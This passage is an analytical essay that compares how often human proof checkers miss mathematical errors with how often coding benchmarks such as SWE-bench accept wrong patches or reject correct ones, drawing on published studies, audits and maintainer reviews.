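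Specialists have made similar mistakes much more recently. In *Univalent Foundations*, a lecture at the Institute for Advanced Study, Vladimir Voevodsky (2014) described two errors in his own published work. He had won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, for work in algebraic geometry. The first error was in a paper he wrote in 1992–93, which several groups studied in seminars and used in their own research. He did not discover that a key lemma was false until 1999–2000, when he lectured on the paper while another leading mathematician, Pierre Deligne, took notes and checked every step. A weaker lemma was enough for all the applications, and the corrected argument appeared in 2006.

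The second error was worse because the paper's main theorem was false. Voevodsky and Mikhail Kapranov had announced the result around 1990. In October 1998 Carlos Simpson released a paper whose argument implied that the theorem was false. Voevodsky and Kapranov had already considered a similar objection and persuaded each other that it did not apply, and Voevodsky continued to believe the theorem until autumn 2013. Simpson had a counterexample but could not identify which step of the original proof was wrong, so other mathematicians could not tell whether the mistake was in the proof or in the counterexample. Voevodsky's *Publications*, the list of his papers, now states that the theorem is false, but says only that the error "probably lies" in the proof of one lemma.

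Disputes end much sooner when someone can point to the faulty step. Cognition and Culture's *Why do mathematicians always agree?* describes how Edward Nelson claimed to have proved that Peano arithmetic, the standard set of axioms for the natural numbers, is inconsistent. Terence Tao and Daniel Tausk identified a specific mistake, and Nelson accepted that the proof failed.

Voevodsky thought his first error had lasted because a technical argument by a trusted author, which resembles arguments known to be correct, "is hardly ever checked in detail". His own case supports this, since the error survived years of seminars and came to light when someone set out to check every step. The seminar readers may have been capable of finding it, but they were reading to learn and use the result.

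Referees do sometimes catch serious errors. Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993 to worldwide publicity, and a reviewer found a serious flaw that took another year to repair, according to Live Science's *Proof by intimidation*. But a famous problem attracts far more scrutiny than an ordinary paper. Even intense scrutiny may be inconclusive. The referees of Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, never managed to certify all of it.

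If readers decide how carefully to check a proof by its author and style, proofs written by language models will be harder to judge, because models write convincingly whether or not the argument is right. Tao told Live Science that bad mathematicians used to be bad writers too, and that AI "has broken that signal". His warning is not a measurement of error rates, but it suggests that people may miss more errors in these proofs than the historical record implies.

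### Missed errors and different standards

Two mathematicians can disagree about a proof because one of them missed an error or because they have different standards for what a proof must contain. Only in the first case has someone made a mistake by their own standard. Pointing out the problem should show which case it is, since a reader who had overlooked it would probably change their mind.

*On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs* (Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues, 2013) reports that 109 research mathematicians disagreed substantially about whether a purported proof in undergraduate calculus was valid. Most of those who accepted the proof did not change their verdict when given a reason that other mathematicians had raised for rejecting it. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to call the proof valid. Inglis and colleagues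 conclude that mathematicians today do not share a single standard of validity.

That explanation fits the results better than carelessness does, though it may not account for every acceptance. People sometimes defend a verdict just because they have already given it. Those who accepted the proof were also less confident than those who rejected it, so some may have been unsure from the start. However, an error rate can't be calculated from the answers without an agreed standard, because every acceptance would be wrong under a strict standard and every rejection would be wrong under a lenient one.

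How much mathematicians disagree about whether a proof is valid depends on the argument. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians’ disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, asked 94 mathematicians about five arguments. The mathematicians strongly agreed that the typical proofs, which used standard methods, were valid, but they disagreed about a visual argument and a computer-assisted one. According to Davies, Alcock and Jones (2021), 62% accepted the computer-assisted argument as valid and 39% accepted the visual one. The mathematicians regarded both as unusual and knew that colleagues might judge them differently. A group of experts can therefore provide fairly dependable reference labels for conventional proofs, but the labels for unconventional ones will depend on which experts the researcher chooses.

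Standards of proof also change. Gwern's *Mathematical mistake/error-rates limit our understanding of rare risks*, an essay on a personal website, gives the example of David Hilbert, who found previously unnoticed gaps in Euclid's proofs, although the theorems were still true. Hilbert was looking for a complete formal system, which Euclid had never set out to provide, so it would be odd to say that two thousand years of readers had misjudged the proofs. Kempe's readers did misjudge his proof, because it fails by the standards of his own time.

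### Grading students' proofs

Course assignments come with a rubric, so graders at least begin from the same written standard. Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *When LLMs Help*, studied teaching assistants in an undergraduate computer science course that requires proofs. They took 30 students' answers to the hardest proof question on an assignment, which had five parts. A graduate assistant, an undergraduate assistant and a language model independently graded each answer, choosing one rubric level for the quality of the solution and another for the quality of the writing.

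The two human graders gave the same rating for solution quality on 130 of 150 parts (86.67%, with a 95% interval from 77% to 95%). Agreement ranged from 100% on the second part to 70% on the fourth. The graders agreed on writing quality 95.33% of the time. Mahinpei and colleagues examined the disagreements and found that one grader had often missed an error.

These figures put a rough lower limit on the graders' error rates. If each part deserves exactly one level of the rubric, at least one grader was wrong in each of the 20 disagreements over solution quality, so their two error rates add up to at least 13.3% and average at least 6.7%. The real average could be much higher, because an error that both graders missed would count as agreement. Some of the 20 disagreements may also reflect different opinions about how serious a mistake was, in which case more than one level could be right.

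Graders in the studies by Ospanov and colleagues and by Gohr and colleagues agreed with each other less often, but they gave numerical marks, which are harder to match exactly than a few broad levels.

The language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, agreed with the graduate assistants on 67.33% of solution-quality ratings and with the undergraduates on 62.67%. The gap was widest on the last part, where the two people agreed with each other 93.33% of the time but each agreed with the model only 33.33% of the time. According to Mahinpei and colleagues, the model often identified a real mistake but penalized it more heavily than the assistants did. It also marked students down for omitting steps the course allowed them to skip, and sometimes for using a different approach from the instructor's.

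Much of this gap therefore seems to come from different grading standards. The assistants knew the course's conventions, while the model had only the problem, the rubric, the instructor's solution and the student's work. That makes the assistants better judges of what the instructor wanted, but it doesn't show that they found more of the mathematical errors. The study had no independent reference label to settle this. The model it used is also well behind current ones.

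People with less training seem to be much worse at judging proofs. Weber (2008) discusses earlier research in which students' first judgments were no better than chance. In one experiment, six of 13 students rejected a flawed proof, but only two did so for a legitimate reason. A pass-or-fail comparison with software would count the other four as correct, even though they had not found the flaw.

### How much published mathematics is wrong?

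Known errors in published papers give only a minimum, because readers may not have found every error. Nautilus reports two errors in about 60 papers by Voevodsky, or roughly 3%. If readers had found only half of the papers with errors, the true number would be four. Even if every error had been found and these papers were a random sample, the true rate could be anywhere from under 1% to over 11%. They were not a random sample, since his field was unusually difficult, which would make errors more common, and his reputation brought his papers many readers, which should have made errors more likely to be found.

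The rate also depends on what counts as an error. In *Correction to “Voevodsky's Motives and Weil Reciprocity”*, Kahn and Yamazaki withdraw a statement in their 2013 paper that a colleague had shown to be false. They say the mistake does not affect the paper's arguments about its main objects. Voevodsky's false lemma was more serious but could be repaired, while his theorem with Kapranov was false. Kempe's theorem was true, but his proof was wrong. Counting all four as wrong papers would greatly exaggerate how often published theorems are false, though the count would still be relevant to how often referees miss errors.

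Some mathematicians suspect that proofs have serious problems more often than the record shows. Andrew Granville of the University of Montreal told Live Science that he suspects even some of the better-known and more closely examined proofs have issues. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London said he took up formal verification because he worried that human proofs were incomplete and incorrect. Both are well placed to judge, but neither estimates how often errors occur. Buzzard is also a leading advocate of proof assistants, as Voevodsky was, and advocates have a reason to remember the times ordinary checking failed.

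Even a low error rate can cause trouble when results build on each other. Voevodsky described a 1986 paper by Spencer Bloch that helped found Voevodsky's field. Soon after publication, Andrei Suslin found a mistake in the proof of its first lemma, which left almost all of the paper's claims unsupported. The new proof took 30 pages instead of one paragraph. It became public in 1993, and mathematicians took many more years to accept it as correct. It also relied on an older result by Mark Spivakovsky. At about that time, Spivakovsky announced a proof of a major conjecture, and people believed the proof for several years before someone found a mistake in it.

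The risk of error accumulates when a theorem depends on many others. If a proof relies on 20 earlier results, and each independently has a 1% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false is about 18%. Voevodsky told Quanta Magazine (2015) that he feared "an accumulation of mistakes" as mathematics grew larger and more complex. The calculation probably overstates the risk for well-known results, because mathematicians have used and re-proved many of them. It is a better guide for recent, specialized work that few people have examined.

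### What referees and later readers add

Referees also judge whether a paper is important, original and clear, so missed errors are only part of the case for or against refereeing. Grayson (2018), in *An Introduction to Univalent Foundations for Mathematicians*, suggests that machine checking would free referees to concentrate on those questions. On this view, a high rate of missed errors would be a reason to have software check correctness while referees keep the rest of the job.

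Mathematicians do not agree much about quality either. In *Diversity in Proof Appraisal*, Inglis and Aberdein (2014) asked 112 mathematicians, 47 of them doctoral students, to rate how well 20 adjectives described a short proof. It proved that if the points in a finite set do not all lie on one line, some line passes through exactly two of them. The proof came from a collection of especially beautiful proofs, whose editors called it "simply the best". The ratings fell into three clusters. In one, 51 people rated the proof highly for beauty, precision and usefulness. Another 25 rated it highly only for usefulness, and the remaining 36 gave it low ratings on every dimension. Human judgment is necessary for questions of this kind, but one referee's opinion of a paper's elegance may not predict another's.

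A second defence of the human system is that checking continues after the referee's review. The sociologist Christian Greiffenhagen describes publication in a journal as often only the first step towards acceptance. Mathematicians accept a result once it has held up over time and others have used it. The system's error rate over decades should therefore be lower than a single referee's. Heawood's objection, Suslin's discovery and the correction of Voevodsky's lemma all came from this longer process.

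However, later use cannot expose a faulty proof of a true theorem, although it may eventually expose a false theorem by leading to a contradiction. Four colours are enough for any map, so no map could have contradicted Kempe's theorem, and someone had to examine his proof to find the faulty step. Voevodsky's lemma was false, but its applications needed only a weaker statement that was true, so years of successful use did not reveal the error.

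The process can also work without leaving a public record. After Simpson's paper appeared, other researchers stopped using Kapranov and Voevodsky's theorem, but none came forward to challenge the authors. Specialists who knew of the doubts could avoid building on a false result, but someone who knew only the original paper could not have known it was in question.

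## How often do tests pass wrong code or fail right code?

In Basili and Selby's experiment, the testers' inputs never exposed 32% of the faults, so automatically checking every output would have missed them too. Test suites for real projects also miss faults because their inputs don't expose them, and they reject some correct code. Much of the recent evidence comes from SWE-bench, because researchers can recheck thousands of model-written patches to see whether the test results were right.

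SWE-bench judges every attempt to fix a bug using tests that the project's developers added or changed to confirm their own fix. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) blame much of the trouble on this reuse, because tests that confirm one patch may not separate other correct patches from incorrect ones.

### How wrong code passes

Wrong code can pass because the tests never run the faulty part. One task in SWE-bench Pro asks for a cache in Flipt, a program developers use to switch features on and off. The tests cover only what happens when the cache returns an error. As Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) point out in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, a patch passes even if its cache never stores or finds anything.

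SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed when they made the original fix, so it sometimes misses a fault that one of the project's other tests would catch. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) describes a patch that changed how Django, a web framework, encodes session data in an older format. The patch passed SWE-bench's tests but fails a decoding test in another file.

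Tests can also run the faulty code without checking the property that matters. Seaborn is a Python library for drawing statistical charts, and its PolyFit function fits a curve to pairs of values, *x* and *y*. One SWE-bench task was to make PolyFit handle missing values. A correct fix leaves out any pair with a missing value. A patch from an IBM coding agent instead removed missing values from *x* and *y* separately, and raised an error if the two lists then had different lengths.

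The original test covered only data in which both *x* and *y* had missing values, and the patch passed. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) added a test in which only *x* had a missing value, and the patch stopped with an error message. The table shows how the patch would treat the four pairs (1, 2), (2, 4), (3, 6) and (4, 8) with different values missing.

| Missing values | *x* after removal | *y* after removal | Result |
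|---|---|---|---|
| Both values in the second pair | 1, 3, 4 | 2, 6, 8 | Correct pairs |
| Only *x* in the second pair | 1, 3, 4 | 2, 4, 6, 8 | Error message |
| *x* in the second pair, *y* in the third | 1, 3, 4 | 2, 4, 8 | Wrong pairs, no error |

In the last case, the patch would match 3 with 4 instead of 6 and fit a curve to the wrong data without warning. The first and last cases run the same lines of the patch, so a tool that records which lines the tests run could not distinguish the two cases.

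The software that reads the test results can also make mistakes. SWE-bench extracts the name and result of each test from a log. The log entry for one Django test took up two lines, and the software recorded "Regression for #9362", a comment on the second line, as the name of the test. After correcting errors of this kind, Yu, Zhu and colleagues found 64 patches on SWE-bench Lite and 79 on Verified that the benchmark had wrongly recorded as passing.

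### How many accepted patches are wrong?

Researchers in automated program repair have long known that a patch can pass every available test and still be wrong, a problem they call overfitting. Martinez and Franch (2026) write in *What's in a Benchmark?* that papers for software engineers typically separate correct patches from overfitting ones, while papers for AI researchers report only how many patches pass.

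Estimates of what share of passing patches on SWE-bench are wrong range from 7.8% to 28.4%. The studies examined different patches and used different methods to show that a patch was wrong. The earliest, *SWE-Bench+* (Aleithan, Xue and colleagues, 2024), relied on people reading the code.

| Study | Passing patches examined | How the study identified wrong ones | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 877, from three tools on Verified | The project's other tests | 7.8% |
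| Aleithan and colleagues | 251, from one agent on the full SWE-bench | Reading by three people | 12.75% |
| Yu, Zhu and colleagues | 584, on 26 under-tested tasks in Verified | Added tests, with human review | 15.7% |
| Yu, Cao and colleagues | 11,041, from 30 agents on Verified | Added tests aimed at plausible mistakes | 19.78% |
| Yu, Zhu and colleagues | 599, on 23 under-tested tasks in Lite | Added tests, with human review | 28.4% |

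The highest figure, 28.4%, is the easiest to misread because it covers only tasks whose tests were already known to be weak. Yu, Zhu and colleagues used a language model to write extra tests for the 300 tasks in Lite and the 500 in Verified, and looked for cases where a model's patch and the developers' patch gave different results. Two people then decided whether the original tests were at fault, and identified 23 under-tested tasks in Lite and 26 in Verified. The rates of 28.4% (170 of 599) for Lite and 15.7% (92 of 584) for Verified include only patches that had passed the original tests on those tasks.

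Across all tasks, these added tests catch far fewer patches. Yu, Cao and colleagues report that the tests lower the top agent's score on Verified from 78.8% to 77.8%, rejecting about 1.3% of its passing patches. The *SWE-ABS* tests lower the same agent's score to 62.2%, rejecting about 21%.

The 7.8% figure is a minimum, because a patch that passed every existing test could still be wrong, but the evidence for it is strong. Wang and colleagues ran all the tests that the projects' developers had written, including those SWE-bench skips, and 68 of the 877 patches failed at least one test that the developers' own patch passed. They repeated those tests 20 times to exclude unstable ones and ignored failures over coding conventions such as stray spaces.

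To look for such patches, the researchers had a language model write tests on which a tool's patch and the developers' patch would behave differently. It succeeded for 29.6% of the passing patches. A difference doesn't prove that the tool's patch is wrong, because the request may allow both behaviours, so the researchers examined 77 of the patches that behaved differently by hand. They judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, and could not decide on the other 51. Extrapolating from the patches they were sure about, they estimate that 11.0% of all passing patches are wrong. If every undecided patch were wrong, the rate would be around 30%.

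Much of the uncertainty therefore comes from the requests, which leave out details needed to judge whether the code is correct. Better tests alone cannot fix this, because someone first has to decide what the program should do.

Aleithan and colleagues faced a similar choice about what to count. They called 12.75% of the patches incorrect and 14.74% incomplete, and another 3.59% changed different files or functions from the developers' patch. They attribute the total, 31.08%, to weak tests. An incomplete fix may well be wrong, but changing a different file is weaker evidence of an error, since a bug can have more than one valid repair.

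The readers may also have made mistakes. One patch that Aleithan and colleagues call incorrect lets Django go through an ordered set in reverse. They say the outputs differ because the developers' version reverses the entire underlying dictionary, while the model's version reverses only its keys. In Python, reversing a dictionary produces its keys in reverse order, so on that description the two versions give the same result and the patch should pass the tests.

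The *SWE-ABS* figure depends on whether the new tests are fair. In one task, Django had to pass a database password to another program through an environment variable, whose value must be a string. The developers' patch converts the password to a string first. The original test used only a string password, so 25 patches without the conversion passed. Yu, Cao and colleagues added a test with a non-string password, which all 25 fail, and they count those patches as wrong. But their summary of the request does not mention such passwords, so a programmer could reasonably say that the new test checks an unstated requirement.

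These percentages are shares of accepted patches, whereas the false acceptance rate is the share of wrong patches that pass. For the top agent in *SWE-ABS*, 62.2% of attempts passed both sets of tests, 16.6% passed only the original tests, and 21.2% failed the original tests. If the stronger tests are right and every attempt that failed the original tests was wrong, the original tests accepted 44% of wrong attempts (16.6 out of 37.8). The same calculation for Wang and colleagues' three tools, counting only the 68 patches that failed the projects' own tests, gives about 10%. The true rate probably depends on the agent as well as the tests, because a stronger agent's mistakes tend to be harder to notice.

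### How right code fails

A test rejects correct code when it checks a detail that the task never states. Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, can also draw diagrams of a program. One task in SWE-bench Verified asks for those diagrams to include type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The developers' fix added a function called `get_annotation`, which the task never mentions, and the tests load that function by name. A patch that draws the right diagrams without a function of that name fails before the tests check any diagram.

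OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) calls a test wide if it checks functionality that the task doesn't mention. It gives an example from SymPy, a mathematics library, where the developers fixed three separate bugs in one change. The task describes only one of the bugs, but the tests cover all three, so a model can fix the bug it was asked to fix and still fail.

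OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 tasks in Verified, with at least six software engineers reviewing each one. In February 2026 it reported that 59.4% of them (82 tasks) had serious flaws in the tests or the description. The tests were too narrow in 35.5% of the audited tasks and too wide in 18.8%, and 5.1% had other problems.

People had already screened all of these tasks for such flaws. In 2024, OpenAI had three experts independently review each of 1,699 SWE-bench tasks and kept 500 for SWE-bench Verified. The reviewers looked for vague descriptions and for tests that would reject valid solutions, yet at least 82 flawed tasks got through. The unfair rejections are therefore partly due to human error, both by the people who wrote the tests and by those who approved them for this use. A reviewer may miss such a flaw even after reading a test closely, because finding it also requires thinking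 of a valid solution that the test would reject.

The screening doesn't seem to have reduced false acceptance either. Aleithan and colleagues judged 14 of one agent's 112 passing patches on Verified to be incorrect (12.50%), almost the same as the 12.75% they found on the full benchmark.

OpenAI's 59.4% covers only the 138 tasks in Verified that it audited, which it chose because its o3 model did not consistently solve them in 64 attempts. Tests that reject correct solutions make a task hard to pass, so tasks with such tests are overrepresented in this set. If none of the other 362 tasks had this flaw, the share for all of Verified would be 16.4%. The audit also counted tasks, while a false rejection rate counts correct patches that fail, and a flawed task may still accept some correct patches. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, found few false rejections when maintainers reviewed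 patches, and OpenAI's result is compatible with that.

False rejections affect benchmark scores more as models improve. The best score that OpenAI cites for Verified is 80.9%, which leaves about 96 failed tasks. If that system had failed all 82 flawed tasks, they would make up about 86% of its failures. But models pass some of them. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible, and its reasoning on one of them included details from the project's release notes. A model that remembers the original fix is more likely to pass a test that requires a name the task does not state.

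Correct code can also fail because of the testing environment. Dan and colleagues describe a task in which required software was missing, so the computer skipped a test and the benchmark counted the skipped test as a failure. For some other tasks, the testing software launched as many as 128 parallel processes for a small test file, crashed and reported that it had run no tests.

### Agents and engineers as auditors

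After auditing Verified, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks. In July 2026 it published an audit of Pro, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, and withdrew the recommendation. An automated filter first flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. Software agents that could read the project's code and run its tests then investigated each flagged task, and a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task.

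The agent-assisted review marked 200 tasks (27.4% of the benchmark) as broken, and the engineers marked 249 (34.1%). The difference was largest for tests that covered too little of the requested behaviour. This was the label engineers chose most often on 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agent-assisted review.

OpenAI interprets the lower figures to mean that the agent-assisted review was conservative and missed some problems. That is plausible, especially for weak tests, because they let wrong attempts pass and so don't produce the failures that would lead an agent to investigate an overly strict test. But engineers may also have marked too many tasks as broken. They began with the description, the tests and the developers' patch, and OpenAI notes that nearby code can often clarify a request that looks vague. The audit had no independent reference labels for checking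 which review was right about the disputed tasks.

The two reviews were not fully independent. The engineers could read the automated analysis after forming a first opinion, and the agents' findings went through a researcher. Both reviews also covered only the tasks the filter selected, so neither could find flaws in the other 445.

Dan and colleagues reviewed the same 731 tasks to prepare their revised version of the benchmark. In one round, audits that relied mainly on language models flagged 200 tasks, a different selection from OpenAI's 200. Twenty-three engineers then spent 404 hours checking every concern and found no basis for those about 45 tasks (22.5%). The most common false alarm was a claim that the instructions gave away the solution.

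The audits also missed many problems. Dan and colleagues repaired the instructions of 119 tasks because the tests checked something the instructions had left out. Only 25 of those repairs came from confirmed audit findings, and the other 94 from a final review of the whole set. In total they repaired or removed 480 tasks, or 66%. For 223 tasks, the only specific change was to the grading files, such as a script that had run far more tests than necessary, so the 66% is not the share of tasks that gave wrong verdicts.

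Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 passes all but four (99.4%) of the 642 tasks that remain, so their tests must rarely reject correct solutions, at least of the kind this model writes. The tests may still accept wrong solutions. The engineers removed 33 tasks with poor test coverage and added a check to one other, but any weak tests they overlooked are still in the benchmark.

### What better tests can achieve

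A test suite that catches more wrong code may also reject more correct code, as Lu and colleagues found with the tests that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote. The table compares that model's averages with those of three other models and includes Youden's *J*, calculated for each.

| Model that wrote the tests | Wrong patches rejected | Correct patches accepted | Youden's *J* |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.57% | 50.20% | 0.39 |
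| Claude Fable 5.1 | 83.74% | 62.19% | 0.46 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.91% | 66.76% | 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.12% | 76.47% | 0.51 |

GPT-5.6 Sol's tests reject the most wrong patches but have the lowest *J* of the four. Its results also vary by benchmark. On DeepSWE, one of the three benchmarks in the study, its tests rejected 96.82% of wrong patches but accepted only 34.26% of correct ones. Even if faults in the official tests explain some of these apparent errors, asking a capable model to write more tests is not a complete solution.

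Generating inputs automatically is an easier way to expand a test suite. EvalPlus (2023), an early example, added 80 times more tests to HumanEval, an older benchmark of short programming exercises. The number of inputs matters less than whether they can expose a fault. KernelBench, which tests routines for graphics processors, used randomly generated inputs. Zhu and colleagues found that gaps in these inputs had inflated the measured share of correct routines by 31 percentage points. They advise varying the type of data, its arrangement in memory and the range of values.

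Generated inputs also need expected results, which benchmarks usually get by running a reference program on those inputs. A fault in the reference program makes the expected result wrong. When the request doesn't cover an input, the reference program may handle it arbitrarily, and a correct program can fail for handling it differently.

Mutation testing looks for weaknesses in a test suite. A tool changes a correct program, for example by replacing a plus sign with a minus, and runs the suite on the altered version, called a mutant. If the mutant passes, the suite probably lacks a needed test, such as one that gives a sorting function a list with repeated elements.

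Yu, Cao and colleagues use a language model to write more realistic mutants, which resemble plausible but wrong fixes for the bug. Three models vote on whether each mutant is equivalent to the developers' patch. If a mutant judged not equivalent passes the tests, the system adds a test to reject it. If one judged equivalent fails, the system loosens the test that rejected it. A system that only added tests would tend to become stricter and reject more correct code.

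This procedure strengthened the tests for 50.2% of the tasks in Verified, but it can add tests only for mistakes that the model produces. If the three voting models misinterpret the request in the same way, they may also label a valid alternative as wrong, and the new test will reject every patch that takes the same approach.

Running two implementations on the same inputs and checking for differences can reveal faults without anyone having to predict them. Wang and colleagues tried this on 133 patches and found differences in 56. Two general-purpose test generators found none, mostly because they failed to produce working tests for these projects.

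The comparison flagged only 45 of the 68 patches that had failed the projects' own tests. It also flagged 215 patches that had passed all of those tests, so each method found problems that the other missed. Comparison cannot detect a fault that both programs share, and when the programs behave differently, someone still has to decide which behaviour meets the request.

A separate implementation can also show whether a test is too strict. When Dan and colleagues revised a task's instructions after an engineer's review, they had a second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the developers' patch, write a solution from the new instructions. They kept the revision only if that solution passed the hidden tests. The developers' patch could not be used for this check because it already contains any unstated details the tests require. Even when one engineer's solution passes, another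 engineer might make a different valid choice and fail.

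## What do reviewers find in code that has passed its tests?

A maintainer can refuse a patch for any reason, including faults that nobody thought to test for and clumsy code that works. In studies, reviewers object to far more of the patches that passed their tests than extra tests reject. Many of these objections concern code quality, so not all of them show that the tests missed incorrect code.

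### Maintainers' verdicts on passing patches

In March 2026 METR published a study in which four active maintainers reviewed patches for tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Two of them maintain scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. The others maintain Sphinx, which builds documentation, and pytest, which runs tests. They reviewed 296 patches by five models, of which 265 had passed the benchmark's tests and 31 had failed, and 47 patches by human developers that the projects had merged. METR did not tell them who had written each patch. The maintainers either accepted a patch or requested changes and gave their main reason.

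The reviewers accepted only 68% of the human-written patches. METR treated this as the rate at which they accept good work, and divided the models' merge rates by it. A model whose patches they merged 34% of the time would therefore score 50%. This adjustment reduced the average gap between the five models' test pass rates and merge rates from 34.9 percentage points to 24.2 (standard error 2.7).

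The two gaps together imply that about 58% of the models' attempts passed the tests and that maintainers would have merged about 23% of all attempts, or 33% after adjustment. Maintainers accepted roughly 40% of the AI patches that had passed, compared with 68% of the human patches.

METR's error estimates leave out the uncertainty in the 68% figure. With only 47 patches, a 95% interval for it runs from about 54% to 80%. The adjusted gap would be about 15 points at 54% and 29 points at 80%, so its size is less certain than the standard error suggests.

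The 68% also shows how inconsistent human review can be, since the projects had merged all 47 of those patches. Much of the disagreement was over finishing touches, as the maintainers rated around 85% of the human patches at least 80% of the way to mergeable. By METR's averages, only about 59% of the passing AI patches reached that mark, so the objections to them were often more serious.

In the main analysis, METR assumes that maintainers would have rejected every patch that failed the tests. To check this, METR had maintainers review the 31 failing patches, which covered 27 issues. The tests had wrongly rejected valid patches on one issue (3.7%), and correcting for this barely changed the results. But METR did not choose these patches at random, and one case in 27 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 18%. If 18% of failing attempts were valid, the adjusted gap would shrink to about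 13 points. METR also relied on the human screening of Verified to remove unfair tests, and OpenAI's audit found at least 82 flawed tasks that the screening had missed.

### Correctness or quality?

METR sorted the maintainers' reasons into three main groups. The first is faults in core functionality, where the patch has bugs or doesn't resolve the issue. The second is damage to other code in the project, and the third is poor code quality, such as verbose code or code that ignores the project's conventions. Only the first two are evidence that the tests missed incorrect code, and SWE-bench even includes tests meant to catch damage to other code.

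METR shows the split in a bar chart without stating the percentages. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* quotes it as saying that "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections were for basic functional errors. The exact share of the gap caused by wrong code is therefore unknown, but studies that rechecked passing patches allow a rough estimate. Wang and colleagues found that at least 7.8% of passing patches on Verified were wrong, and Yu, Cao and colleagues found 19.78%. If those rates applied to the patches in METR's study, wrong code would account for 4 to 11 of the 34.9 points, or an eighth to a third of the rejections.

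On that estimate, most of the gap reflects code quality and the maintainers' strictness. The estimate could be too low, because maintainers may notice faults that none of the added tests exposed. At the top of Wang and colleagues' range, with 30% of passing patches wrong, wrong code would explain about half of the rejections. The maintainers could also be mistaken about correctness, and METR reports no later test of the faults they named.

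The reasons for rejection varied between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more faults in the core functionality of its passing patches. With Claude Opus 4, some attempts that would earlier have failed now passed the tests, and maintainers rejected them only for quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality. However, the *SWE-ABS* tests rejected about 21% of the passing patches by the top agent in that study, so these changes may not mean that passing patches are becoming more reliable.

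In a smaller comparison, METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large projects and passed the developers' tests 38% of the time (plus or minus 19 points). METR's own staff, who were not maintainers of these projects, then reviewed 15 of its patches. They found none ready to merge, including the four that had passed the tests. The table shows the share of patches with each kind of problem.

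| Problem | Passed the tests (4 patches) | Failed the tests (11 patches) |
|---|---|---|
| Core functionality missing or wrong | 25% | 100% |
| Too few tests written | 100% | 91% |
| Documentation missing or poor | 75% | 89% |
| Formatting or type errors | 75% | 73% |
| Other quality problems | 50% | 64% |

The tests separated working code from broken code fairly well, but quality problems were almost as common in the patches that passed as in those that failed. One of the four passing patches had a fault in its core functionality, though with so few patches the true rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 70%. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a passing patch mergeable, about a third of the 1.3 hours that the tasks had originally taken. The human solutions to these tasks changed more than 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 in the 2026 study,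 so there was more for reviewers to object to.

### Limits of the maintainer study

Projects normally run automated tests and formatting checks on every proposed patch, which is called continuous integration. METR could not provide these checks to the maintainers because it had to use old versions of the projects. *Agentic Software Engineering* (2025) cites work in which many patches that passed their unit tests failed these wider checks, because of style or hidden regressions. The projects' own checks might therefore have caught some of the problems that the maintainers found by reading. METR also told the maintainers that the patches had passed an automated grader, which may have made them less likely to look for broken functions.

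Other features of the study could have widened or narrowed the gap. Maintainers might have recognized old human patches and accepted them more readily, which would make the AI patches look worse. METR helped the models by asking maintainers to overlook missing tests, but gave each model only one attempt, while human developers usually revise their work after review. The adjusted gap was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest each had a single reviewer, so nobody can tell how much of the difference between projects is due to the reviewers.

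The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is well behind current models. METR found that merge rates improved 9.6 points a year more slowly than test pass rates, but the difference was not significant at the 5% level. When METR included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. The study is therefore good evidence of a gap between the two rates for models from 2024 and 2025, but weak evidence about whether the gap is growing.

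### Requirements that tests leave out

A complaint about quality can become a matter of correctness once someone writes the requirement down. *SWE-Gate* (2026), a benchmark based on what maintainers ask for in review, includes a patch that added a way to leave certain fields out of a program's output. The first version worked, but a reviewer noticed that it changed a public interface, which would break other people's programs, and suggested adding an optional parameter instead. The first version would have passed a test of the new feature but failed a test that checks whether code written for the old interface still runs.

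In this case a person had to notice the missing requirement, but software can check it from then on. Other requirements are harder to turn into tests. *SWE Atlas* (2026) evaluates refactoring, which means reorganizing code without changing what it does, using both tests and rubrics based on professional code review. On tests alone, every model would have passed 60% to 80% of the tasks, but their scores under the rubrics were much lower. Refactoring is meant to improve the code's structure, and tests of its behaviour can only show that the change didn't break anything.

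Security faults are more serious, and functional tests often miss them because these tests check what ordinary users do, while attackers look for inputs that ordinary users would never try. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, built 186 tasks from real projects in which developers had written a feature with a security fault and later repaired the fault. They removed the feature and asked coding agents to rewrite it from a description that did not mention security. They then ran one set of tests for the feature and another for the security fault.

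The best agent in the study, SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet, passed the functional tests on 57% of tasks, but its solution was also secure on only 11.8% of tasks. This means 79.3% of its working solutions had a vulnerability. When the researchers warned the agents about the type of weakness involved, the code became more secure, but functional correctness fell by 7 points.

These figures come only from tasks where a person had already made a security mistake, so they are not rates for ordinary code. Zhao and colleagues kept a task only if the developers' original version passed the functional tests and failed the security tests. The figures also don't show that human reviewers are better than tests at finding such faults. In all 186 cases, a vulnerable version had entered the project, so any review it received had missed the fault too, and the security tests were written only after someone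 discovered the problem.

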